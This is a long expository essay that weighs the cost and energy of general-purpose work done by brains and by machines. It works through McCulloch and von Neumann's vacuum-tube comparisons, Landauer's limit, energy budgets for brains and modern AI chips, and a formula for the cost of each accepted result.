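# The cost of doing general-purpose work with machines and with living things

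## What is being compared, and how to count the cost

A person sees, walks, handles objects, talks and plans on the energy in ordinary food. The same body can take up a job it has never done before without anyone rebuilding it. Engineers have made machines that do some of these things, often using large data centers, factories and budgets. The cost argument is that a machine with an organism's range of abilities would cost too much for anyone to build or use. It concerns general-purpose work, meaning many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

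Humans use little power. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's consumption at 20 watts, which supports perception, memory, learning, thinking and motion. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the same figure as about 400 kilocalories of food a day and puts the brain's share of the body's energy intake at 20 to 25 percent, which implies 80 to 100 watts for the whole body. Oxygen use gives similar values. According to *Synapses*, a resting 70-kilogram adult consumes 250 milliliters of oxygen a minute, of which the brain takes about 49. At roughly 20 joules per milliliter, that is 83 watts for the body and 16 for the brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) uses a lower value for the brain, 12 watts.

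Twenty watts for the brain and 100 for the body are round numbers for someone at rest or nearly so. When a laborer delivers 75 watts of mechanical work through a shift, the muscles use about 300 watts, because muscle turns only about a quarter of its fuel into work. The brain's 20 watts cover only control, such as directing a walk, and not the energy the legs use to walk.

### The argument, premise by premise

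The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician John von Neumann gave the argument its early form in the late 1940s, when they compared the parts of brains with the parts of computers. Stripped of any particular technology, it runs as follows:

1. Organisms do general-purpose work cheaply.
2. A machine that does the same work must match the organism's complexity.
3. Artificial parts cost more than the natural parts they replace.
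4. Therefore the machine will not pay.

Popular writing of the 1960s already contained most of this. Thomas (1965), in *Computers*, called man the best example of a general-purpose computer and said the brain is about a hundredth the size of a computer but has ten thousand times as many components. The first premise also appears in a joke from the same period. *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)* reports, at second hand, that NASA described man as the "lowest-cost, 150-pound, nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labor can mass-produce.

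Stiefel and Coggan's argument that energy rules out a superintelligent machine on current chips depends heavily on their claim that equal intelligence requires computation of equal complexity in the same time, and that clever programming cannot substitute for it. They compare the case to an ox and a car, which are built differently but do the same work when pulling a cart a given distance. The comparison supports their claim less than it seems to, because the car does the same work on the cart without anything like the complexity of an ox. If thinking resembles hauling in this respect, a machine has to match only the result and may do so by simpler means.

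Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it must still do the same amount of computation, because clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable. Their claim is about general-purpose work, so success at one narrow task, such as getting through a maze, does not refute it. A system would refute it by handling a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with far less computation than a brain uses.

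This point makes a large numerical difference. To estimate the power that a superintelligence would need, Stiefel and Coggan multiply four numbers: the power of one brain, the efficiency advantage of brains over chips, the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed, and the factor by which it must do so. They based the efficiency advantage on a detailed simulation of mouse cortex by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaling this up to a human brain and correcting for speed gave them a factor of 2.7 × 10^13. Surpassing one person by a factor of three would then take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

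But the power needed to simulate a brain's molecules and cells is the power needed to do its work only if the work requires that detail. Stiefel and Coggan allow that a machine without the biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient, which would bring their figure for one person down to slightly less than American generating capacity. That is still an absurd amount of power for one mind, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the level of detail assumed.

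### How strong a conclusion

"Will not pay" has at least three readings, and the evidence that would count for or against them differs.

The most modest claim is that the machine costs too much with present technology. Stiefel and Coggan take this view of superintelligence, which they consider impossible with present semiconductors but possible in principle, perhaps with large organic molecules in place of silicon. Current prices, power measurements and trials on real tasks are all relevant to such a claim, and a cheaper chip or a better program can later overturn it.

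A bolder claim is that the machine will never be worth its price. This is an economic forecast, and a high price today is weak evidence for it. Its defenders must explain why costs will stop falling before they reach the value of the work, or why buyers will always do better with people or simpler equipment. Thomas described a small case of the latter, in which businesses had installed computers for operations so simple that the machine required too much money and effort. The relevant evidence includes long-run price trends, the economics of building one machine for many tasks, and records of what employers have bought.

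The boldest claim is that physics makes any artificial system cost more than the natural one. The evidence would have to come from the laws that limit energy per operation (the joules that one elementary step takes) and from how close brains and chips come to those limits. But an organism is a physical system, so its existence proves that matter can do general-purpose work on about 100 watts. A law that ruled this out for machines would have to apply to things that people make but not to things that grow. A limit on a particular material, such as silicon, is easier to defend, but machines could be made of other materials. Even if machines always used more energy, they could still be worth buying, because energy may be a small part of what the buyer pays.

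### Energy, hardware, ability and results

People who disagree about the cost argument are often counting different things. Four in particular need to be counted separately: energy, the price of hardware, the fixed cost of acquiring an ability, and the cost per accepted result.

Energy is the easiest measure to compare but often the least informative about money. A body running at 100 watts uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour in an hour. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws ten times as much power uses 15 cents of electricity an hour. If the person earns $40 an hour, the machine could draw about 2,700 times the body's power before its electricity bill equaled the wage. Energy can still be decisive when the machine draws many thousands of times the body's power, and it matters at smaller ratios for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

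The price of hardware is what someone pays for the machine, and it means little unless we also know how many hours the machine is used. Thomas reports that the first UNIVAC computers went to the American government for about $250,000 each, and that later models sold for about $1.5 million. Few small firms on Wall Street could afford that, so the electronics company RCA set up a shared computing center there for businesses that needed expensive equipment only for short periods. Each customer paid for a fraction of the machines' time, although the price of the machines had not changed.

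Acquiring an ability is a separate expense. Users of the IBM-701, a large computer of the early 1950s, each wrote their own programs, and Thomas estimates that the duplicated effort usually cost more than a year's rental of the machine. So they formed groups to pool their work, which made sense because a finished program costs little to copy. The corresponding expense for a modern AI model is largely training. For a person it is upbringing and schooling, and nobody can copy the resulting abilities into another person.

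Cost per accepted result is the total cost, including checking and failed attempts, divided by the number of results good enough to use. The total should include the wages of the people who work around a machine, because leaving them out can distort the figure badly. In Thomas's account, the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch had filled half of its main office with $4.5 million worth of computer equipment, and the operation still required more than 200 people.

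The cost of human work is usually counted as a wage, which is the price of a person's time. A wage depends on how scarce the skill is and what else the worker could earn. It does not measure the cost of raising and educating the worker, most of which parents and taxpayers paid. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses wages to compare the cost of human experts with that of language models (programs that generate text). It estimates how long an expert needs for a problem and multiplies that time by a market rate of pay.

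For a buyer, the right comparison is between a worker's wage and a machine's price. Finding out whether nature or engineering does the work with fewer resources requires counting what it takes to make both the person and the machine. Comparing a model's entire training bill with the brain's 20 watts answers neither question, because it counts the making of the model but not of the person. The joke about unskilled labor relies on a similar mistake, treating the production of a capable adult as free.

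### A formula for cost per accepted result

The buyer's comparison fits in one line:

C = F/N + (r + v)/p

The cost per accepted result is C = F/N + (r + v)/p. F is the fixed cost, which the owner pays once however often the system runs, and N is the number of accepted results over which it is spread. Each attempt has a running cost r, which includes energy, hardware time, wear and any wages, and a checking cost v. An attempt succeeds with probability p, so one success takes 1/p attempts on average, and running and checking those attempts costs an average of (r + v)/p.

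Erol and colleagues use a shorter version, in which the expected cost of a correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. It becomes infinite when a model never succeeds. Their results, from models released in 2024 and early 2025, show that a model with a low price per attempt can still be an expensive way to get a correct answer. Two-digit addition cost about $0.00005 a problem with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and about $0.02 with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. Problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, cost $15.33 each with the small model available and $2.85 with o1 available. Both AIME figures assume that the buyer turns to a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper.

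Their version leaves out F and v, and neither is always small. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that taking a majority vote among a model's parallel answers costs almost nothing, while using a separate network to verify them can cost significantly more. Human checkers can cost even more.

Suppose that a system costs $1 billion to develop, that each attempt costs $2 to run and $3 to check, and that half of the attempts succeed. Attempts and checks then come to $5/0.5, or $10 per accepted result. The rest depends on volume:

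| Accepted results | Fixed cost per result | Attempts and checks per result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $10 | $1,010 |
| 33.3 million | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $10 | $11 |

If a person delivers the same result for $40, including failures and checking, the machine costs little more than a quarter as much per result at a billion results. At a million, it costs 25 times as much as the person, because the fixed cost is spread over fewer results. The two break even at about 33 million results. Even if running the machine cost nothing, each result would still cost $6 in checks, plus its share of the fixed cost.

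*EULER* (2026), an experiment in mathematical research, calculated cost in nearly this way. It tested a system of several AI agents, added the cost of computing to the cost of human time at $200 an hour, and divided the median total per task by the rate of verified solutions. A buyer's total bill depends on the mean, which a few very expensive tasks can push well above the median. The calculation also left out 552 hours of development work. At the same hourly rate, that work is a fixed cost of $110,400, which adds $9,200 per result if spread over a dozen results and about 11 cents if spread over a million.

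The full system in *EULER* cost 1.03 times as much per verified solution as a simpler direct search with experts at $100 an hour, 1.12 times as much at $200 and 1.21 times as much at $400. Its relative cost rose with wages because it included expert labor. The uncertainty range at $200 was 0.91 to 1.36, so the experiment does not settle which method is cheaper.

The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that attempts are independent, so a second try at a task is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that the system always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is still 0.5, but retrying the tasks it can't solve would add cost without ever succeeding. A sensible buyer would try each task once, for $5, and pay the person $40 for each task the system fails. The average cost is then $25 per task before fixed costs,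 compared with $10 under the formula and $40 for the person alone.

The other assumption is that checks catch every failure. If half of all attempts succeed and checks miss one failure in ten, the buyer accepts one bad result for every ten good ones. If each bad result does $500 of damage, that adds $50 to the cost of each good one. The machine that produced a billion results at $11 each then costs $61 per good result, compared with $40 for the person.

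## The early argument from the number and cost of parts

In the late 1940s nobody could work out the cost per accepted result of a thinking machine, because none existed. But people could count parts, and they had a theoretical reason to. In 1943 McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had described networks of idealized neurons, each of which fires or stays silent depending on the signals it receives. Von Neumann explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a September 1948 lecture, that they had shown such a network can carry out any behavior that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. He thought this refuted the claim that no mechanism could do what a nervous system does. It left open whether the network would be a practical size.

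### Ten billion vacuum tubes

In a 1949 paper, "The Brain as a Computing Machine", McCulloch treated the brain as some ten billion relays, or switches, each of which either sends a pulse or doesn't. The fastest artificial switch in the computers of the day was the vacuum tube, in which a wire grid controls the flow of electrons from a heated cathode to a plate. ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer, had about 10,000 tubes by his count, which gave it no more relays than a flatworm. He wrote that a computer with as many tubes as a person has neurons would not fit in a large building, and would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

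His estimate of the power was too low. According to von Neumann, ENIAC had about 20,000 switching elements and gave off 150 kilowatts, or 7.5 watts per element. Ten billion of them would need 75 gigawatts. The Niagara River carries about 5,700 cubic meters of water a second and drops about 50 meters at the falls, so the falls can supply at most 2.8 gigawatts. The power stations on the two banks use a longer drop and can generate nearly 5 gigawatts. The machine would have needed about 15 times that much. The river could have cooled the machine, since 75 gigawatts would warm the water by only about 3 degrees Celsius.

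Half a million ENIACs, at 30 tons each, would weigh 15 million tons. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) reported that IBM's SSEC, a computer with about as many switching elements as ENIAC, cost $300 an hour to run. At that rate, half a million of them would cost $150 million an hour to run, or $1.3 trillion a year, more than four times the gross domestic product of the United States in 1950.

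Breakdowns would have stopped the ten-billion-tube machine in any case. McCulloch understood von Neumann to consider one malfunction every four hours tolerable in a machine of a few thousand tubes. If 4,000 tubes have one failure every four hours, ten billion equally reliable tubes would have one about every 6 milliseconds. Engineers were struggling with far smaller machines, and The Saturday Evening Post reported that the record for running without an error was about two days.

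McCulloch also misstated the brain's power, though this does not affect the comparison. He reasoned that the brain warms a pint of blood by one degree Fahrenheit every minute, which takes a quarter of a kilocalorie, and he gave this as 2.4 watts. A quarter of a kilocalorie a minute is about 17 watts, close to the modern figure.

### The price of a neuron

McCulloch then compared prices. Even if producing a man cost $1 million, he wrote, each neuron would come to less than a mil, which is a tenth of a cent. Dividing $1 million by ten billion neurons gives a hundredth of a cent each, a tenth of McCulloch's limit. A tube that cost a dollar would be 10,000 times as expensive as a neuron.

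Neurons also come already connected, whereas someone has to wire each tube into place. McCulloch pointed out that genes don't contain enough information to specify every connection in a brain. They can specify only a moderately complicated machine, which builds a more complicated one, and so on until the last one builds the brain. The million dollars therefore covers assembly as well as parts, though not upbringing or schooling.

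McCulloch attached a condition to this argument that later retellings tend to omit. He wrote that "engineers cannot hope to compete with nature" until they can print cathode, grid and plate on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. Even then, he added, they would have to work out how to give each device several grids, because whether a large neuron fires depends on particular combinations of signals from as many as a thousand endings on its surface. He thought the most exciting parallel was the arrangement of electrodes on the transistor, which Bell Laboratories had announced the year before.

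So the comparison was a judgment about manufacturing in 1949. McCulloch still held it six years later, when he opened a symposium in New York on machines that simulate the brain. In a statement reproduced in History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014), he said that nature had supplied a working model, so nobody needed to ask whether such machines were possible in theory. But he expected engineers to take a long time to match the brain, a three-pound computer that runs on 25 watts.

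### Why the tube compared so badly

Von Neumann estimated that a vacuum tube takes up about a billion times the volume of a neuron and uses about a billion times the power. A tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second, while a neuron needs at least 1/200 of a second to fire and recover, so the tube is 5,000 times as fast. He cut this to 2,000 because tubes in a computer are idle part of the time, then rounded it to "somewhat over 1000". Since the tube needs a billion times the volume and power for about a thousand times the speed, it is about a million times less efficient.

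That factor of a million compares energy per operation, and ENIAC's figures give a similar ratio. At 7.5 watts and a million operations a second, a tube uses 7.5 microjoules each time it switches. A neuron's share of 17 watts is 1.7 billionths of a watt, or about 9 trillionths of a joule per pulse at 200 pulses a second. The tube therefore uses roughly 860,000 times as much energy per operation. This ratio somewhat overstates the neuron's advantage, because von Neumann allowed for the tube's idle time but not the neuron's. McCulloch put the usual firing rate nearer 20 pulses a second, and at that rate each pulse uses ten times as much energy.

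Von Neumann traced the difference in size between vacuum tubes and neurons to the distance across which control takes place. In a tube, this is the gap between cathode and grid, about a millimeter. In a neuron, it is the thickness of the cell membrane, which he took to be about a micron, a thousandth of a millimeter. This 1,000-fold difference in length corresponds to a billion-fold difference in volume. The voltages also differ by a factor of about 1,000, from tens of volts in a tube to tens of millivolts in a neuron, so the electric fields are about equal.

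This explanation no longer holds. Electron microscopes have since shown that the membrane is less than 10 nanometers thick, a hundredth of what von Neumann assumed. That makes the ratio of lengths at least 100,000 and its cube at least 10^15, and the fields are no longer similar. But the factor of a billion in volume does not depend on the explanation, since it can be calculated by dividing the brain's volume by its number of neurons and comparing the result with the space a tube needs.

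### Size, reliability and theory

Von Neumann thought that three things kept machines far simpler than brains: the size of their parts, the unreliability of those parts, and the lack of an adequate theory.

He blamed materials for the size and the unreliability. A tube contains pieces of metal with only a vacuum between them. If engineers put the pieces closer together, a small vibration can make them touch, and the current may then weld them together permanently. An injured nerve membrane, by contrast, usually closes up after a short delay.

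Reliability mattered because one wrong step can ruin a whole calculation. A typical problem might take 10^12 operations, so the chance of error in each had to be well below one in 10^12, but telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations. A nervous system performs perhaps 10^20 operations in a lifetime and keeps working while some of its parts fail. When a part of a computer failed, the operators had to stop the machine and find the fault at once, using methods that assumed there was only one.

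Organisms need more signals to achieve this tolerance. A nerve that senses pressure encodes it in how often it fires. Expressing a number of about a million this way takes about a million pulses, while a computer needs about 20 binary digits. Losing one pulse hardly changes the number, while losing one of the computer's digits may change it completely. In this extreme case, the nerve sends 50,000 times as many signals as the computer, which cancels most of the nerve's advantage in energy per signal.

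Formal logic could establish whether a finite series of steps reaches a result, but it did not account for how many steps that takes or the chance that one of them goes wrong. Von Neumann thought engineers were unlikely to build much more complex machines without a theory that covered both, and he considered it inconceivable that they could build one as complex as the brain without it.

### The transistor changes the figures

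Ten years later, von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), lectures that Yale published after his death, added the transistor to the comparison. Neurons were ahead by a factor of 10^8 to 10^9 in size and power, and artificial parts were ahead by 10^4 to 10^5 in speed. That made the neuron about 10,000 times as efficient, down from a million in the earlier comparison.

The transistor's great advantage was that it could run on as little as a tenth of a watt, compared with 5 to 10 watts for a tube. Ten billion such transistors would draw 1 gigawatt, less than half the output of Niagara Falls, so by 1958 the falls could have powered McCulloch's machine.

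Von Neumann also warned that counting neurons might understate the number of parts in the brain. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of inputs, the proper unit to count is the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Counting synapses would raise the total by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100.

Popular writers soon noticed the change. Halacy (1962), in *Computers—The Machines We Think With*, described a machine the size of the Pentagon that would have needed its own Niagara for power and cooling and cost more than the world could afford. This appears to be McCulloch's comparison, although Halacy wrote that designers had made plans for such a machine, and McCulloch had offered it only as an illustration. Halacy treated the machine as out of date because transistors had shrunk computers "immediately and dramatically". He reported that designers hoped to match the brain's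 packing density, which he put at 100 billion parts per cubic foot.

The joke about man as a cheap computer dates from the same years. Today in Science History's *Servomechanism … mass-produced by unskilled labor* traces an early printing to the anthropologist Ashley Montagu in the *Journal of Neuropsychiatry* for September–October 1963. Montagu defined man as the only "150 pound nonlinear servomechanism that can be wholly mass-produced by unskilled labor". A servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to correct its own errors. Montagu was writing about overpopulation, and he repeated the line in material for Senate hearings on the subject in 1965. His version mentions neither computers nor low cost, which both appear in the wording that *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)* takes from the book *Race Against the Machine*. The credit to NASA is doubtful without a NASA document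 from 1965, and Montagu may have been repeating a joke he had heard elsewhere.

### The same comparison with a modern chip

Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI work that went on sale in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, more than 20 times McCulloch's count of neurons. It draws about 1,000 watts, and buyers paid roughly $30,000 to $40,000 for it. At the higher price, ten billion transistors cost about $1,900, and each one costs about $0.0000002, a five-hundredth of what McCulloch allowed for a neuron, even without correcting for inflation.

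Each transistor takes up a patch of silicon less than 100 nanometers across, but von Neumann preferred to measure how tightly parts can be packed. If the chip and its cooling fill two liters, each transistor has about a tenth as much space as a neuron.

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube, 1948 | Transistor, 1958 | Transistor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space per part (cm³) | 10^-7 | about 100 | 10 to 100 | about 10^-8 |
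| Power per part (watts) | 1 to 2 × 10^-9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| Most operations per second | 70 to 200 | 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Power for ten billion parts | 10 to 17 watts | 75 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 48 watts |

Energy per operation has changed the most. A transistor on this chip draws about 5 billionths of a watt, and the chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. If only one transistor in a hundred switches in any cycle, each switching takes about 2.4 × 10^-16 joules, which is still far above the thermodynamic minimum. A neuron that draws a billionth of a watt and fires 200 times a second uses 5 × 10^-12 joules per pulse. By von Neumann's measure, the transistor is now about 20,000 times as efficient as the neuron.

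But a transistor does much less than a neuron. Suppose each of the ten billion neurons has a thousand inputs, McCulloch's upper figure, and each input needs one transistor. The machine then needs 10^13 transistors, or 48 chips, which cost $1.9 million and draw 48 kilowatts. That is about twice the million dollars McCulloch imagined and 2,800 times the power of the brain. If each input needs 100 transistors, the chips cost about $190 million and draw 4.8 megawatts. The machine was impractical in 1949 under any assumption about what a neuron does, but whether it is practical today depends mostly on that assumption.

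### Where the argument went wrong

The comparison was accurate for vacuum tubes, but it could show that machines would never compete only if technology stopped improving, which neither man expected. Von Neumann said in 1948 that something might displace the vacuum tube, though probably not for a few years. McCulloch named an improvement that would change his mind, and chipmakers later achieved something close to it. They print transistors with light, in layers that include insulating films a few atoms thick, but they use silicon instead of plastic.

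The comparison also assumed one tube for each neuron. This was doubtful even then, because the number of switches was a poor guide to what a machine could do. A fast part can do the work of many slow ones by doing their jobs one after another, if the machine can store the intermediate results. ENIAC stored numbers in tubes, which was so wasteful that its 30 tons of equipment could hold only 20 ten-digit numbers. Von Neumann calculated that storing a single twelve-digit number with its sign this way takes 196 tubes. Magnetic cores and drums could store numbers without using tubes for each digit. In 1948 he already expected the next computers to need only 2,000 to 6,000 switching elements, because their designers treated memory differently.

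Von Neumann recognized that some steps need the results of others and cannot run at the same time, so a method that suits a brain may not suit a computer, or the reverse. A machine that does one thing after another also needs more memory than one that does many things at once. He expected efficient brains to do many things at once and efficient computers to do fewer things at a time, but faster. Modern AI chips are closer to the brain in this respect, with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel.

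Reliability turned out to be less of an obstacle than von Neumann feared. If one transistor in a hundred switches each cycle, a B200 takes about 25 seconds to perform 10^20 switching operations, the number he estimated for a nervous system in a lifetime. Most of the improvement came from better parts, but theory helped too. In his foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil credits the mathematician Claude Shannon, who proved in 1948 that enough redundancy can make messages sent over an unreliable channel as accurate as desired. Shannon's paper came out in July and October of that year, before and after von Neumann's lecture. Chips still do not heal as a membrane does, so someone has to replace them when they fail.

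Von Neumann's suspicion that some abilities have no short description has held up better than his figures. It matters because the McCulloch–Pitts result applies only to behavior that someone can describe completely. It is easy to describe how to recognize a neatly drawn triangle, but the description gets longer as it covers triangles with curved sides, missing sides or sides suggested only by shading, and triangles are a tiny part of what people recognize. He thought the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. Engineers later got machines to recognize objects without writing such a description, by adjusting the connections in artificial networks until they gave the right answers on large numbers of examples. That made training a major expense, which a count of parts does not include.

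## The energy that computation needs in brains and in chips

A modern transistor uses far less energy per operation than a neuron, but each operation also does far less. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether living tissue has a physical advantage that engineers could never copy. Answering that requires knowing the least energy any computation can take and how far above that minimum brains and chips operate.

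### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, the memory could be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in one particular state, whatever it held before. Its entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this takes heat of at least

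E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 kelvin). It applies to both cells and silicon because it depends on the number of states and the temperature, not on the material. The limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules in a body at 37°C and 3.3 × 10^-21 joules in a chip at 70°C.

Some parts of a cell come fairly close to Landauer's limit. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) uses a general version of the limit, in which the minimum work is kT times the fall in entropy. A ribosome, which builds proteins, selects one of 20 amino acids at each step, so the minimum is kT ln 20, or 1.2 × 10^-20 joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, which supply about 26 times that energy. Copying DNA takes 165 times the minimum. Synapses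 are much less efficient, using 10^5 to 10^8 times Landauer's limit according to estimates cited in the paper.

No useful computer could run at Landauer's limit. A memory keeps its bit because an energy barrier separates the two states, but random heat sometimes pushes the bit over the barrier, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. At a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the memory holds nothing. Keeping errors to one in 10^20 operations, which a B200 performs in less than half a minute, requires a barrier of 46 kT, about 66 times Landauer's limit.

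Speed costs more still. A circuit that raises and lowers its voltages gradually can recover most of the energy in each bit, and taking twice as long roughly halves the loss. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors abruptly and lose nearly all of it as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that transistors working this way could eventually use between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.)

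In theory, a reversible computer, which never discards information, could avoid the limit. The physicist David Wolpert doubts that this would save energy in practice, and says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that physicists now regard the idea as a non-starter.

### What the brain spends its energy on

Neurons signal by letting charged atoms flow through their membranes, and the brain uses most of its energy to pump those atoms back. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these flows for rodents and attributed 47 percent of signaling energy to the pulses that neurons send, 34 percent to the receptors that pick up signals at synapses, 13 percent to maintaining the resting voltage and 3 percent to recycling glutamate, the chemical that carries most signals across synapses.

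Researchers had assumed that each pulse lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, as in the squid's giant nerve. Later measurements in mammalian cortex found an excess of only 24 percent. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, therefore cut the share for pulses to 21 percent and raised the share for receptors to 50 percent. They assumed that housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, takes a quarter of the cortex's total energy. Their predicted total is below what experimenters have measured in rats, probably because housekeeping takes more than a quarter.

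These budgets divide energy among the parts of a cell, so they don't show how much goes to computing. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) separated the energy a neuron uses to process its inputs from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Much of the brain's commonly cited 20 watts goes to neither. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Levy and Calvert's audit and reports that 8.9 of the 17 watts available to the brain are lost as heat.

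Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that the brain uses only 5 percent more energy on demanding tasks than at rest. For a 20-watt brain, the difference is about 1 watt. The other 19 or so keep the brain alive and ready, whether or not it is working on a task.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, estimates that a synapse uses about 100,000 ATP molecules, or 10^-14 joules, each time it passes on a signal. He puts the energy of a pulse at about a billion ATP molecules, or 10^-10 joules. Another estimate starts from the energy use of the whole cortex divided by its number of synapses. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) does this for primates and finds 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse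 per second, or 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^-14 watts. If each synapse passes on about one signal a second, this comes to about 2 × 10^-14 joules per signal, counting all of the cortex's energy use.

Levy and Calvert's figures give a similar value. Their 3.6 watts, divided among about 150 trillion synapses in the human cortex with one event a second each, come to 2.4 × 10^-14 joules per event. Computation alone uses 7 × 10^-16 joules per event.

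### What a chip spends its energy on

Dividing a chip's power by its peak speed gives a comparable figure for the energy the whole chip uses per operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each takes 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Nvidia rates its successor, the B200, at 2.25 × 10^15 such operations a second on 1,000 watts, or 0.44 picojoules each. With 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise, the B200 uses 0.11 picojoules per operation. Real programs rarely reach these speeds, so they use more energy per operation.

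Arithmetic accounts for only part of the energy that chips use, and moving data can take far more. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules. Fetching a bit from separate memory chips takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. The gap can be wider for simpler operations. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a comparison in which fetching two 32-bit numbers takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

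Wires use a lot of energy because each one has to be charged before it can carry a signal, and chips contain kilometers of wire. The energy needed to charge a wire is roughly its capacitance per unit length, times its length, times the square of the voltage. Shrinking the transistors doesn't help much, because the capacitance of a centimeter of wire has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007.

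A chip can spread the energy of fetching a number over many operations by using the number repeatedly. A language model multiplies each stored parameter by an incoming signal and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. If the chip processes one request at a time, the fetch adds 40 picojoules to each operation, about 90 times the B200's rated energy per operation. If it processes 100 requests together, the fetch adds only 0.4 picojoules.

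A brain avoids this energy use because each synapse stores its own strength and uses it where it is stored. The engineer Jacob Cannell estimated the difference in an online essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). A brain-sized artificial network has about 10^15 bits of connection strengths. Moving them 3 centimeters from memory to processor takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes about 300 kilowatts. The brain has to move only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about one neuron for every 10,000 connections.

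### Brains and chips on one scale

| What counts as one operation | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Ribosome adding an amino acid | 3 × 10^-19 | 110 |
| Transistor switching (B200) | 2.4 × 10^-16 | 80,000 |
| Synaptic event, computation only | 7 × 10^-16 | 230,000 |
| Synaptic event, all costs | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
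| 4-bit arithmetic operation (B200, whole chip) | 1.1 × 10^-13 | 37 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic operation (B200, whole chip) | 4.4 × 10^-13 | 150 million |
| Fetching a 16-bit number from memory | 8 × 10^-11 | 27 billion |
| Pulse from a neuron | 10^-10 | 33 billion |

Comparing a transistor with a pulse, as von Neumann compared tubes with neurons, now puts the chip ahead by a factor of about 400,000. (The earlier estimate of 20,000 assumed that neurons fire 200 times a second, but they average closer to once.)

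The ranking reverses for synapses, which use less energy than a chip doing equivalent work. A synapse scales a signal by its own strength and adds it to the neuron's total, which a chip can imitate with one multiplication and one addition. At 4-bit precision, the B200 uses 11 times as much energy for these two operations as a synapse uses for one event, and at 16-bit precision it uses 44 times as much. If the chip has to fetch the strength from memory each time, it uses about 4,000 times as much.

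The brain's energy advantage grows much larger if the chip must also reproduce the biology. Sandberg notes that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a nerve membrane, take about 1.2 million operations to simulate one second of one small piece of a neuron. If every synapse must be simulated this way, the B200 uses 26 million times as much energy as the brain. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs about a hundredth of the operations.

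On some whole tasks, the chip again uses less energy. Sandberg observes that a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 100-watt processor that sorts the list in 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule, about 7 million times less. Even if we count only the extra watt that the brain uses on a demanding task, the computer uses 360,000 times less energy.

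In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss used a count of operations to estimate that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with 10 watts for the brain. Closing this gap, a factor of 10^12, would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years if each doubling takes three years.

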